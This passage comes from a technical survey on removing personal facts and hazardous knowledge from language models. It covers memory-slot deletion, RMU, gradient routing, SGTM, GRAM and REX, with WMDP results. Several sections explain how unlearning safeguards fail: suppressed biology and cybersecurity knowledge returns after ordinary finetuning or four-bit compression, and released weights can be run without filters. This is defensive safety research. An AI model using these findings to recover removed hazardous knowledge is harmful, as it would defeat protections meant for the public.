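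The test for pretrained facts is the strictest, because the model must behave as if it had never been trained on the data. Researchers train a second model without the data and compare the two. The first model can fail by doing worse than the second on the removed data, as well as by doing better. In *Models Designed to Forget*, Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier without a tenth of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. It still labelled 92% of the missing photographs correctly, about the same as for ordinary test photographs, so a model that got them all wrong would fail the test. Similarly, a language model that was never trained on text about Alex may still name a plausible employer.

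### Undoing a recorded write

If a write changed only slots, restoring a snapshot reverses it exactly, because every parameter has its old value again and the model computes what it computed before. Gao and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. One of their writes changed 80 of the table's 320 million rows. It changed the answer to the target prompt and left the outputs for unrelated prompts identical to the last bit. Restoring the rows reversed the write. The snapshot for such a write holds only 12,800 numbers. For a training step with 500 slots in Lin and colleagues' model, it would hold 512,000, still far fewer than a billion.

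An overlay needs no snapshot because the original table never changes. The developer deletes the overlay, or the part of it that belongs to one user. Wu's software for reading the overlay computes at higher numerical precision than the original model, so even an empty overlay gives slightly different outputs. He therefore checks a deletion by comparing the resulting outputs with those of an empty overlay in the same software.

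In Singh's INLAY, a developer removes an edit by deleting its row, but even this could lead INLAY to apply the wrong edit. INLAY applies an edit only if it matches the question clearly better than the second-best match. Once the row about one Alex is gone, a row about another Alex might become the best match and pass this check.

Undoing an edit restores the fact it replaced. If an edit changed Alex's employer from Lab M to Lab N, undoing it makes the model output Lab M again. That is right if the edit was a mistake, but not if Alex wants the model to output no employer.

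If training continues with AdamW after the developer restores the slots, the optimizer's running averages can carry the deleted text's influence into later steps, so the developer has to restore those averages too.

### When later writes changed the same slot

Suppose facts A and B share a slot that holds a single number, starting at 0. Each write moves the number halfway towards a target, as Wu's update rule does with a weight of ½. Writing A with a target of 8 moves the number to 4. Writing B with a target of 2 then moves it to 3. Without A, writing B would have moved the number from 0 to 1, so deleting A should leave the slot at 1.

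| What the developer does | Slot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Both facts remain |
| Restores the value from before A | 0 | B is lost as well |
| Subtracts the change of 4 that A made | −1 | The correction is too large |
| Restores the value from before A and writes B again | 1 | Correct |

Subtraction overshoots because B's write had already erased half of A's change. Only 2 of the original 4 remained, and subtracting 2 from 3 does give 1. More generally, if A changed the slot by $a$ and the later writes had weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the part of A that remains is

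$$a\,(1-w_1)(1-w_2)\cdots(1-w_n).$$

A developer with a log of these weights could delete A without repeating any later write, provided that the weights would have been the same without A. In Wu's method they might have been different, because the writer sets each weight partly from the slot's current contents and the number of earlier writes to it, both of which A changed.

How many later writes the developer has to repeat depends on the writer. Wu's plain writer processes each text without using earlier writes, so the developer has to repeat only the later writes to slots that A changed. With the memory-aware writer, A may have influenced what the writer later stored in other slots, so the developer has to repeat every write after A. Training slots by gradient descent has a similar problem, because each gradient depends on the slots' contents at the time.

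Setting the slot's overlay to zero, as Wu did with the eight slots for a colon and line break, does not solve the problem because it deletes the whole slot. In the example, it would remove B along with A.

EngramEdit has no order of writes to repeat within a batch. In the earlier example of two conflicting facts, only the private slots moved, by 0.909 and −0.909. If the developer deletes the second fact's private change, the first fact still works. But if EngramEdit had received only the first fact, it would have moved the shared slot and that fact's private slot by 0.476 each, so the slots still reflect the deleted fact. This hardly matters for an ordinary correction, but to pass the strict test the developer must solve the equations again without the second fact.

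Such cases may be fairly rare, since more than nine in ten edited facts in Cai and colleagues' longest run shared no n-gram with another edited fact. The equations for those facts are independent of the rest, so the developer can remove the changes made for them without affecting the solution for any other fact.

### Storing facts as a sum

A memory can avoid repeated writes altogether if each fact contributes a separate term to a sum. Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, attach such a memory to a frozen language model. Fact $i$ has a key $k_i$, a vector of length 1 computed from the text that should call it up, and a value $v_i$ that represents the answer. A single matrix holds all the facts, and a query $q$ reads from it as follows:

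$$C = \sum_i \beta_i\, k_i v_i^\top, \qquad C^\top q = \sum_i \beta_i\,(q^\top k_i)\, v_i$$

$\beta_i$ is the recorded strength of fact $i$. To delete fact $m$, the developer subtracts $\beta_m k_m v_m^\top$. Later writes only added their own terms, so the result, apart from rounding, is the matrix that would exist if the developer had never stored $m$.

Related facts have similar keys, which helps the memory to recognise paraphrases but also mixes the facts together. When the model looks up fact $j$, it also retrieves some of fact $m$, in proportion to the similarity of their keys. Deleting $m$ therefore changes the result for $j$ by exactly

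$$-\beta_m\,(k_j^\top k_m)\,v_m.$$

Abdulla and colleagues measured these changes in a memory of 1,024 artificial facts, with 50 deletions for each kind of key:

| Keys | Median change for remaining facts | Average change for the most similar fact |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| Correlated by topic | 1.8% | 16.1% |
| Correlated, with the common part subtracted | 1.2% | 18.4% |

The 18% change comes from removing the deleted fact's interference, and no remaining fact decoded to a different answer. The researchers also prove that any remaining fact the memory was guaranteed to recover before a deletion is still guaranteed to be recovered afterward.

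TANSAR may keep faint traces of a deleted fact in the average of all stored text embeddings, which it subtracts when it computes keys, and in the map from the model's hidden state to the keys, which it trains on paraphrases of stored facts. Deletion updates the matrix, the list of facts, the links between them and the logical rules, but not this average or map.

In a language model's memory layer, the softmax makes the weight of each retrieved slot depend on the others, so the layer does not work as a simple sum. If a developer removes a slot and its key, another slot enters the top $k$ and all the weights change. If the developer only sets the slot's value to zero, the slot still takes up part of the total weight. Abdulla and colleagues point out this dependence for softmax memories in general.

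*Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) tested subtraction in a trained model with about 0.2 million parameters. The model read a text containing five random key-value pairs and stored them in a single vector. Subtracting one pair reduced the model's accuracy on it to 4.3% on texts of the training length and 3.1% on texts four times as long, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other four pairs stayed at about 84%. The deletion was this complete partly because random pairs cannot also be in the model's weights, whereas many real facts are.

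### Keeping facts out of the weights

Deleting an entry from an external memory is useful only if the model has not also learned the fact. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to ensure this during pretraining. Small annotation models mark the facts in the training text, such as names and dates. The language model learns to produce a special token where a fact should come, and gets no training signal for predicting the marked words. When the model produces this token, the software uses the model's hidden state to find the closest entry in an external memory, inserts the entry's text, and lets the model continue. The memory built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, each linked to its source document.

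They tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They added the authors' biographies to the memory and finetuned a model with 360 million parameters on the annotated text. They then deleted the entries for 5% of the authors, without further training, and compared the resulting model with one finetuned only on the other 95%.

A statistical test found no significant difference between the two models on questions about the deleted authors ($p > 0.05$), and the model remained useful for other questions. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains an ordinary model to make its old answers less likely, also damaged answers about authors the model was supposed to retain.

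The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the facts are gone. The 5% test covers only 200 questions about ten authors, so a small difference could go unnoticed. It also compares the models' behaviour over the whole set, where one or two surviving facts would barely affect the result.

Feldman and colleagues also measured what a larger training run had left in the weights by preventing the model from searching its memory:

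| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM with memory | Co-LMLM without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| PopQA, rare subjects | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| SimpleQA | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| T-REx, completing factual sentences | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |

Most of the model's advantage comes from the memory, but without it the model still completed a third of the T-REx sentences. Some of these were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests a country. Others may be facts that the annotation missed, which the model learns from the text in the ordinary way. In a check of 25 documents, the annotation missed 19 of 723 facts.

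Facts about invented authors are also easier to delete than facts about real people. A well-known fact can appear in thousands of documents, and each document may have its own entry for it. The link to the source document makes it easy to delete everything from one page, but not to find every page that states the same fact. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) cites an audit of limited-memory language models, the family that includes Co-LMLM, as evidence that deleted documents can resurface through retrieval.

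Deletion can also produce a wrong answer instead of no answer. Co-LMLM accepts the closest entry if it is similar enough to the query. After Alex's entry is deleted, the closest remaining entry might give the employer of somebody with a similar name.

### Deleting training images

Laguna and colleagues use a similar idea for image classification. Their method, MUNKEY, gives each training image a fixed key and a learned vector for details specific to that image. To classify a new image, the model finds the stored images with the most similar keys and uses their vectors along with the new image. During training, the method randomly hides either the image or the vector so the model learns to use both. Deleting a training image means deleting its key and vector.

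They compared the result with a MUNKEY model retrained without the deleted images. They measured accuracy on test images, remaining training images and deleted images, as well as the success of a membership inference attack, which is an attempt to tell whether an image was in the training data. After deleting 10% of the images, the average difference from the retrained model was 0.56 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.27 on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. For the best method that changes an ordinary model after training, the corresponding differences were 2.71 and 2.93 points. Methods of that kind took between 23 seconds and 32 minutes, while deleting the keys took almost no time.

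The rest of the network had still trained on the deleted images, so Laguna and colleagues describe the separation as a tendency built into the design rather than a formal guarantee. When they switched off the memory, the attack on the remaining network did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the network kept few details of individual images, although a stronger attack might find more. A language model would be a harder case because it has to generate the fact, not just choose one of a few classes.

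Wang and Liu's model meets the strictest standard for deleting text that a model has read in its prompt but not trained on. It encodes each block of the prompt separately, so deleting a block leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never read it. In an ordinary transformer, the stored states for later words depend on everything before them, so the software has to recompute those states after a deletion. Wang and Liu note that their guarantee does not cover the weights. In a copying test, deleting the relevant blocks lowered accuracy from about 60% to 36%. Accuracy did not fall further because the model could still use its weights and the text in the current block.

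### Removing a fact learned in pretraining

If the model learned a fact in pretraining, the developer has no write to undo and no entry to delete. The developer could find the slots that the model reads for a sentence about Alex's job and set them to zero, but this may fail in several ways.

The backbone may also hold the fact, as the tests with emptied tables showed. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) finds that ordinary models store facts about people and things mainly in their feed-forward layers. Models with memory tables still have most of these layers.

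As with edits, a different wording, such as a nickname, another spelling or a name in another language, may lead to slots that the developer did not change. The developer could search a large corpus for all the phrases that mention Alex, but would still have to decide which of their rows matter.

Even if every slot and weight that stores the fact were removed, the model might infer it from other facts. If it still stores the facts that Alex runs the chemistry group and that this group belongs to Lab N, it can infer that Alex works for Lab N. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* therefore aims to remove all the facts about an entity. This suits a request to forget a person, but not a request to forget one fact and keep the rest.

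The slots may also serve other facts. The rows for Alex's full name may help the model recall everything it knows about Alex, and about other people with the same name. Covering more ways of asking about the job therefore puts more unrelated knowledge at risk. A memory layer with learned keys might separate the facts better, but nobody has shown that it does.

Zero is also a doubtful replacement value, because a model trained without the pages about Alex would have filled those slots with information from other text, and its backbone would have adapted to those contents. Passing the strict test would require estimating what the slots would have contained.

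An overlay is a poor tool for deleting a fact because it is easy to undo. It can cancel a slot's original contents or direct the model to another answer, but it leaves the original table unchanged, so anyone who has the files can switch the overlay off and recover the fact. To remove the contents, a developer has to change the table itself and delete the old copies.

Apparently, no one has published an experiment that deletes an individual pretrained fact from a memory layer or n-gram table and compares the result with a model trained without that fact. The closest test is probably by Pouransari and colleagues, who blocked a part of their model's memory that held a large body of related knowledge rather than one fact.

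A direct test would be feasible with a model the size of Lin and colleagues'. Researchers could pretrain two models on the same text, but add documents about a hundred invented people to the training data of only one. In the model trained on those documents, they could then change the slots for half of these people, and test both models with direct, reworded and indirect questions. Questions about the other half would show how much the deletion damages related knowledge.

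### Legal duties to erase personal data

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data. There are exceptions, such as when the law requires the organisation to keep the data. The article does not mention model parameters or set a technical test for erasure, such as comparison with a retrained model.

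Laguna and colleagues cite this right and a Californian privacy law as reasons for their work. Erasing a fact from one memory does not show that the organisation has erased it everywhere, so Fountzoulas overstates the case by presenting subtraction as the basic operation that such duties require. Wang and Liu are more careful and state that exact deletion from their memory does not certify compliance with any law.

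There is not yet evidence that deleting slots removes personal data from a model that was pretrained on it. It is safer to keep such data out of the training text, or to store it in a separate memory from the start.

Facts that a developer wrote for one user after release are easier to delete, especially if each user has a separate overlay. Deleting the overlay removes the writes, but the same information may remain in snapshots, backups, the source text and the log of changes. A log that is useful for audits can keep the fact that the user asked to erase, so the developer could record only that a deletion took place and when.

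If users share one table, the developer may have to repeat later writes to the same slots to delete Alex's fact exactly, and so may need to keep the texts that other users supplied. If each user has a separate overlay, deleting one user's data does not require keeping other users' texts.

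## Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers may want to remove whole areas of knowledge as well as single facts. A model that learns from web text picks up information that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter dangerous requests, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters. If the model has a memory table, a simple remedy might be to find the slots that hold the dangerous material and empty them before release.

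This would work only under four conditions:

- The hazardous knowledge sits in parameters that the developer can identify.
- Little of it lies anywhere else in the model.
- Little useful knowledge depends on the same parameters.
- The knowledge does not return when someone trains the model further on ordinary data.

It is easy to see which memory table slots a model reads when it processes a text, but the knowledge may not be stored in them. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still answered many factual questions with its table emptied, and the Metis-1.6 models hardly used their tables. According to *Think Twice*, their average gate values stayed at or below 0.0141 even after post-training, and the memory changed the residual stream by less than 0.85% of its length.

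Locating knowledge in the backbone is no easier. *AI Engram* (2026), which is unrelated to DeepSeek's design, describes a method that failed to make Llama-3.2-1B forget some of TOFU's invented authors when it left out the query and key matrices in attention and the gate matrices in the feed-forward layers. The paper concludes that those matrices store the memories. But queries and keys determine which earlier words a token draws on, and gates determine what passes through a layer, so changing them might only block access to facts that the model stores elsewhere.

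### Why a domain is harder than a fact

A fact such as Alex's employer has one subject and one answer, so a developer can at least try to list the phrases that retrieve it. But a hazardous domain contains thousands of facts, along with methods and general understanding, and has no clear boundary.

Most researchers measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026) reports that WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. The test is only a proxy, because a model that picks the wrong option might still describe a dangerous method if asked in another way, and many questions cover knowledge that is harmless by itself.

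WMDP comes with collections of biology and cybersecurity texts, called forget corpora, that represent the knowledge an unlearning method should remove. *SHRED* (2026) checks how well these texts cover WMDP's questions by searching them for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one such word appeared in the corpus for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were accidental. Models must therefore have learned many of the answers from other text, so ranking slots by how heavily the model reads them for the forget corpus would rely on an incomplete sample of the domain.

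The knowledge is also spread over many internal features. Farrell, Lau and Conmy studied two small Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into components that people can often interpret. Changing a single biology feature made a model fail some of the WMDP biology questions with little effect outside biology, but each feature covered only a subset of the questions. Setting a feature to zero did not work, so the researchers had to set it to negative values. Zeroing memory slots may also fail to delete knowledge, although slots and features are different things.

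### Why later unlearning often only suppresses

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights of a finished model. The creators of WMDP proposed one that has become a standard baseline, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\,\|\phi(t) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\,\|\phi(t) - \phi_0(t)\|^2$$

where $\phi(t)$ is the model's internal state for token $t$ at one chosen layer, $\phi_0(t)$ is the same state in the original model, and $u$ is a fixed random direction. The constant $c$ sets how far to push the state, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect general text. On hazardous text, the first term replaces the usual state with a meaningless one. The second keeps the states for general text where they were.

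RMU typically changes only a few early layers. In one recent comparison, it changed three of the 40 layers in a Qwen model and left every later layer unchanged. Those later layers may still hold the hazardous knowledge but receive input they can't use. If further training restores the early layers' normal output, the knowledge becomes available again.

The disturbance can also affect answers to harmless questions. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested an RMU-treated model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It scored 56.4%, but only 29.4% when a WMDP question came before each MMLU question. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the model correctly named chlorophyll, but it produced gibberish when the question had a preface about biosecurity.

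Their own method moves the hazardous states towards nearby states from general text instead of in a random direction. Its score fell from 56.6% to 43.0% under the same conditions, so the longer prompt alone can't explain RMU's collapse. An ordinary MMLU score can therefore fail to reflect damage to the useful knowledge closest to the hazardous domain.

Several results suggest that the hazardous knowledge survives such treatment. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* summarises experiments from 2024 that used two sets of facts, chosen so that learning one set would not help a model guess the other. If retraining on one set also brings back the other, the model must still have held those facts. According to the summary, no technique the researchers tested removed a significant fraction of the information.

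*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per weight, which people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. Compression adds no knowledge, so any knowledge that returns must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three depths of unlearning: changing the model's outputs, weakening its internal representations, and true forgetting, in which the model matches one that was never trained on the data. They argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, because an attacker may have the weights. None of the methods they survey achieves it.

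### Gradient routing

A developer can decide in advance where a model will store hazardous knowledge, instead of searching for it in the finished model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this, using a mask that determines which parts of the network each piece of text may update during training. The mask works like the one in sparse memory finetuning, except that it applies to a layer's outputs instead of to slots.

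Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, direct what the model learns from the target text into them, and delete them after training. A short round of training on general text then repairs the damage.

The first experiment used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The target was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. When every target story was marked, filtering them out of training gave the most robust removal. When some were unmarked, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also hurt performance on other stories more.

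Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned to predict words about forests, they also help predict words in unmarked stories about forests. This reduces the prediction error on those stories, leaving less for the rest of the network to learn. In another model, they directed only the word "California" into one component of the internal state. The words most strongly associated with that component then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not marked.

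They also tested a model with 700 million parameters, directing 20 common virology words into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The table gives the model's loss, where higher values mean worse prediction. The last column gives the loss after the model was repaired on general web text and briefly retrained on two virology documents.

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
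|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology corpus | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons initially hurt performance on general text even more than on virology, so the model had also been using them for general text. After the repair, performance remained 0.182 worse than before deletion on virology, but only 0.032 worse on general text. The effect also appeared on words other than the 20 chosen ones. These results are evidence of selective removal, but the lasting loss of virology knowledge was modest.

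No method can fully separate hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge if both rest on the same understanding. As Cloud and colleagues point out, general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Leaving only texts about weapons out of the training data may remove too little, while leaving out all of biology makes the model useless to biologists. Cloud and colleagues hope only that routing will offer a better compromise.

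### Training with reserved parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block for the target domain. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parameters used for prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
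| Marked as target | All | Reserved ones only |
| Marked as general | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unmarked | All | All |

The rule for target text keeps knowledge of the target domain out of the general parameters. The rule for general text trains the model to work without its reserved parameters, so setting them to zero after training does less damage.

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology, 3.7% of the text, as the knowledge to remove. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general ability, SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than either form of filtering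 did. SGTM also slowed learning, which was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

The researchers then retrained each model and measured how much biology text it needed to match a model that had learned from everything:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on the finished model | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology left out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects left out | 350 | 92 million |
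| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM resisted recovery of the removed knowledge seven times as long as RMU and about as long as filtering. Its slightly weaker general ability may explain some of this resistance. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability, the two regained the knowledge at similar rates in the later stages.

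To study missing labels, researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled, deleting the reserved parameters left the model with as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled text. A filter that missed the same text would let the model learn from all of it.

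This leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is also much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology. The Wikipedia model was too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the evidence for SGTM comes entirely from prediction loss on harmless subjects. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model without the knowledge could still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

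### Removable modules

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends this approach to several domains at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, want one model that can give a vetted virology laboratory more knowledge than it gives the public. Beside the main feed-forward network in each layer, they add a small module for each sensitive domain. The layer's output is

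$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main network and is always on, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 for a module in use and 0 otherwise.

Text from a sensitive domain always updates that domain's module, and it updates the rest of the model with a probability that the developer chooses. A higher probability helps the model learn the domain but keeps the domain's knowledge less separate from the rest of the model. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it.

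The researchers ran their main test on a model with 800 million parameters, using four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each domain. The researchers measured performance by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Even a model never trained on the domain scores well above zero, because general language skills help it predict any text.

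With the module for a domain removed, GRAM performed about as well on that domain as a model trained on data filtered to exclude it. GRAM also stayed close to the filtered model after retraining on about half a million tokens from the domain, while a method that unlearned the domain after training lost most of its effect. GRAM needed one training run to cover five combinations of knowledge, whereas filtering needed five runs.

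LoRA did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. The researchers trained a base model without the sensitive data and then added a LoRA for each domain. GRAM did better when they removed half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA then treated the unlabeled text as general text, so the main model learned the sensitive domains too. Their compute ratio on removed domains was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, which kept every module active on unlabeled text.

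This is encouraging, since no developer can label a web-sized corpus perfectly. But the experiment removed labels regardless of content, while a real classifier would tend to miss unusual or disguised documents. If those documents differ from the labeled ones, the module may absorb less of their content. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open problem in a blog post about the work.

They also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the domain to keep. At every size, GRAM's performance on the removed domains was close to that of filtering. As the models grew, performance on the removed domains fell further behind that of an ordinary model of the same size, probably because larger models learn more domain-specific knowledge and less of their performance comes from general language skills. Larger models were still better at the removed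 topics than smaller ones in absolute terms. The results for the two largest sizes come from a single run each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend.

All of these results measure how well the models predict text. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive instruction training. Anthropic supported the work but has not applied the method to its production models.

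### Moving knowledge after pretraining

SGTM and GRAM require training a model from scratch, whereas REX, from October 2026, starts with an already trained mixture-of-experts model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies REX to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each layer of the Qwen model has 256 experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token.

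REX first looks for experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. For each expert $i$, it computes

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

where $f_i$ is how often the router selects that expert. This is a simpler relative of the slot scores in sparse memory finetuning. An expert that the router selects for 12% of hazardous tokens and 10% of general ones scores 2 points, while one with 8% and 1% scores 7. REX copies the eight highest-scoring experts in each layer and weakens the originals, in the Qwen biology test by half.

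Training then proceeds much as in SGTM. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and the model processes general text without them. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. After this training, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight for biology text across the three models, and 35% to 47% for cybersecurity text. Finally, the developer removes the new experts.

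Removing the new experts lowered Qwen's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 81.8% to 62.9%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues therefore also applied a light version of RMU to the remaining weights, which lowered the score to 32.4%. Putting the new experts back into this cleaned model raised it to 80.8%, and the paper's headline figure of 48.4 points is the difference between these two scores. On MMLU, the same two models differ by 2.9 points.

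The 48.4 points overstate how much of the knowledge only the new experts held. Before the cleanup, removing them lowered the score by 18.9 points, so the rest of the model could answer many of the questions without them. In the Qwen test, the relocation stage trained the other experts and the router, while the new experts stayed copies of existing experts with a little added noise. When the new experts are put back into the cleaned model, they may supply knowledge that the other weights also hold but that RMU has made hard to use.

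The effect depends on which experts are removed. On Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

### What further training brings back

Jin and colleagues next trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material. The table shows the Qwen results on WMDP's biology questions, with MMLU after the training:

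| Version | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Best existing method (RMU) | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| REX's cleanup without the experts step | 41.6% | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| REX, trained without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| REX, trained with the new experts, then cut again | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

RMU lost most of its effect, although the training text had nothing to do with biology. REX's score rose by only 10.4 points when the new experts were present during the training. According to Jin and colleagues, the router sends related text to those experts, so much of what the model relearns is stored in them and is removed when the developer cuts them out again.

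The run without the new experts better shows the difference between removal and suppression. It ended at 63.0%, almost the same as the score after cutting and before the cleanup (62.9%). On Intern-S2, the corresponding figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. Ordinary training appears to have undone the cleanup but not the cut. On Gemma, part of the cleanup survived, since the score ended at 55.7%, compared with 70.2% after cutting alone.

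For a published model, the 63.0% may also be the more relevant figure. Someone who downloads the public version does not have the removed experts, so they can't train with them attached. The 42.8% describes the model as released, after the developer's own finetuning. Jin and colleagues did not report what happens when a user trains that model further.

The results also vary between models and domains. After the same training, with the new experts attached, Intern-S2 rose from 29.6% to 55.0% on biology. On cybersecurity, Qwen stayed near chance (28.2% to 27.3%), while RMU rose from 27.5% to 40.6%. In all six combinations of model and domain, REX ended with a lower WMDP score than every existing method that left the model usable.

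The 2.9-point drop understates the side effects because it compares two versions of a model that REX had already changed. Compared with the original Qwen model, the MMLU score fell by 5.2 points in the biology test. Most of the loss was in subjects close to the target. On Intern-S2, REX scored 68.2% on MMLU's biology and health subjects, compared with 85.8% when Jin and colleagues applied only the cleanup. On all other subjects, the two scores were within a point of each other.

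### What carries over to memory slots

These experiments give some support to the idea of removing knowledge by deleting the parameters that store it. A model can learn to concentrate a domain in chosen parameters, and deleting them seems to remove the knowledge for longer than suppressing it with an unlearning method. But this required special training, which a memory table from ordinary pretraining has not had. Its slots hold whatever helped the model predict its training text, and the same text also updated the backbone, which may therefore hold some of the same knowledge.

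An expert is also much larger than a row. Qwen3.5 has 35 billion parameters and 10,240 experts, so each expert holds at most 3.4 million numbers. A row in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* holds 256, and each hash head selects from about 16 million rows. One expert can therefore be as large as about 13,000 rows. An expert can compute on its input, whereas a row only supplies a fixed vector. Removing rows could be more precise because they are smaller, but a developer would have to find many more of them, and the skills that make facts dangerous may not be in the table at all.

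In a memory layer with learned keys, a developer could reserve a block of slots for marked hazardous text. Because the query depends on context, the model might come to read the reserved slots when processing unmarked text on the same subject too, as absorption requires. The developer would have to block those slots when training on general text, or the model would never be trained to work without them. REX deals with the same problem by hiding the new experts from the router before it chooses.

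Hashed n-gram memories are less suitable because the wording alone determines which rows are used. The phrase "the virus", for example, maps to the same rows in a vaccine textbook and in a dangerous protocol. A developer could add a separate table for marked text, but unmarked text could use what was learned in that table only where it contained the same phrases or others that happened to hash to the same rows. With either kind of memory, the developer would also have to stop hazardous text from updating the backbone, as SGTM does.

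Two related designs remove knowledge in units closer in size to slots. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models in which each source of training text has its own random selection of neurons from a shared pool. Setting those neurons to zero removes what is specific to that source. This is useful when a publisher withdraws its books, but hazardous knowledge appears in many sources, and related sources get unrelated selections. Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, in *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, store each document's finetuning updates in small, removable sets of parameters. They report good results on TOFU's invented authors, whom the original model had never encountered.

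Adding a memory to a finished model would not move its existing knowledge into that memory either. Pouransari and colleagues attached memories of about 10% of the model's size to frozen open models and trained the memories on 1.1 trillion tokens. The models got better at questions about specific facts, but all their earlier knowledge remained in the frozen weights. REX only partly avoids this limitation, by weakening some of the original experts and retraining them on general text.

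No WMDP results seem to have been published for removing slots from a memory layer or an n-gram memory. The nearest evidence comes from Pouransari and colleagues, who blocked part of their model's memory and found that it lost most of its knowledge of atomic numbers. But atomic numbers are a short list of separate facts, and the researchers did not check whether further training would bring the answers back. For a hazardous domain, a low WMDP score after emptying some slots would mean little without three other measurements: the score after emptying equally many random slots, the drop in accuracy on neighbouring subjects such as medicine, and the score after ordinary finetuning.
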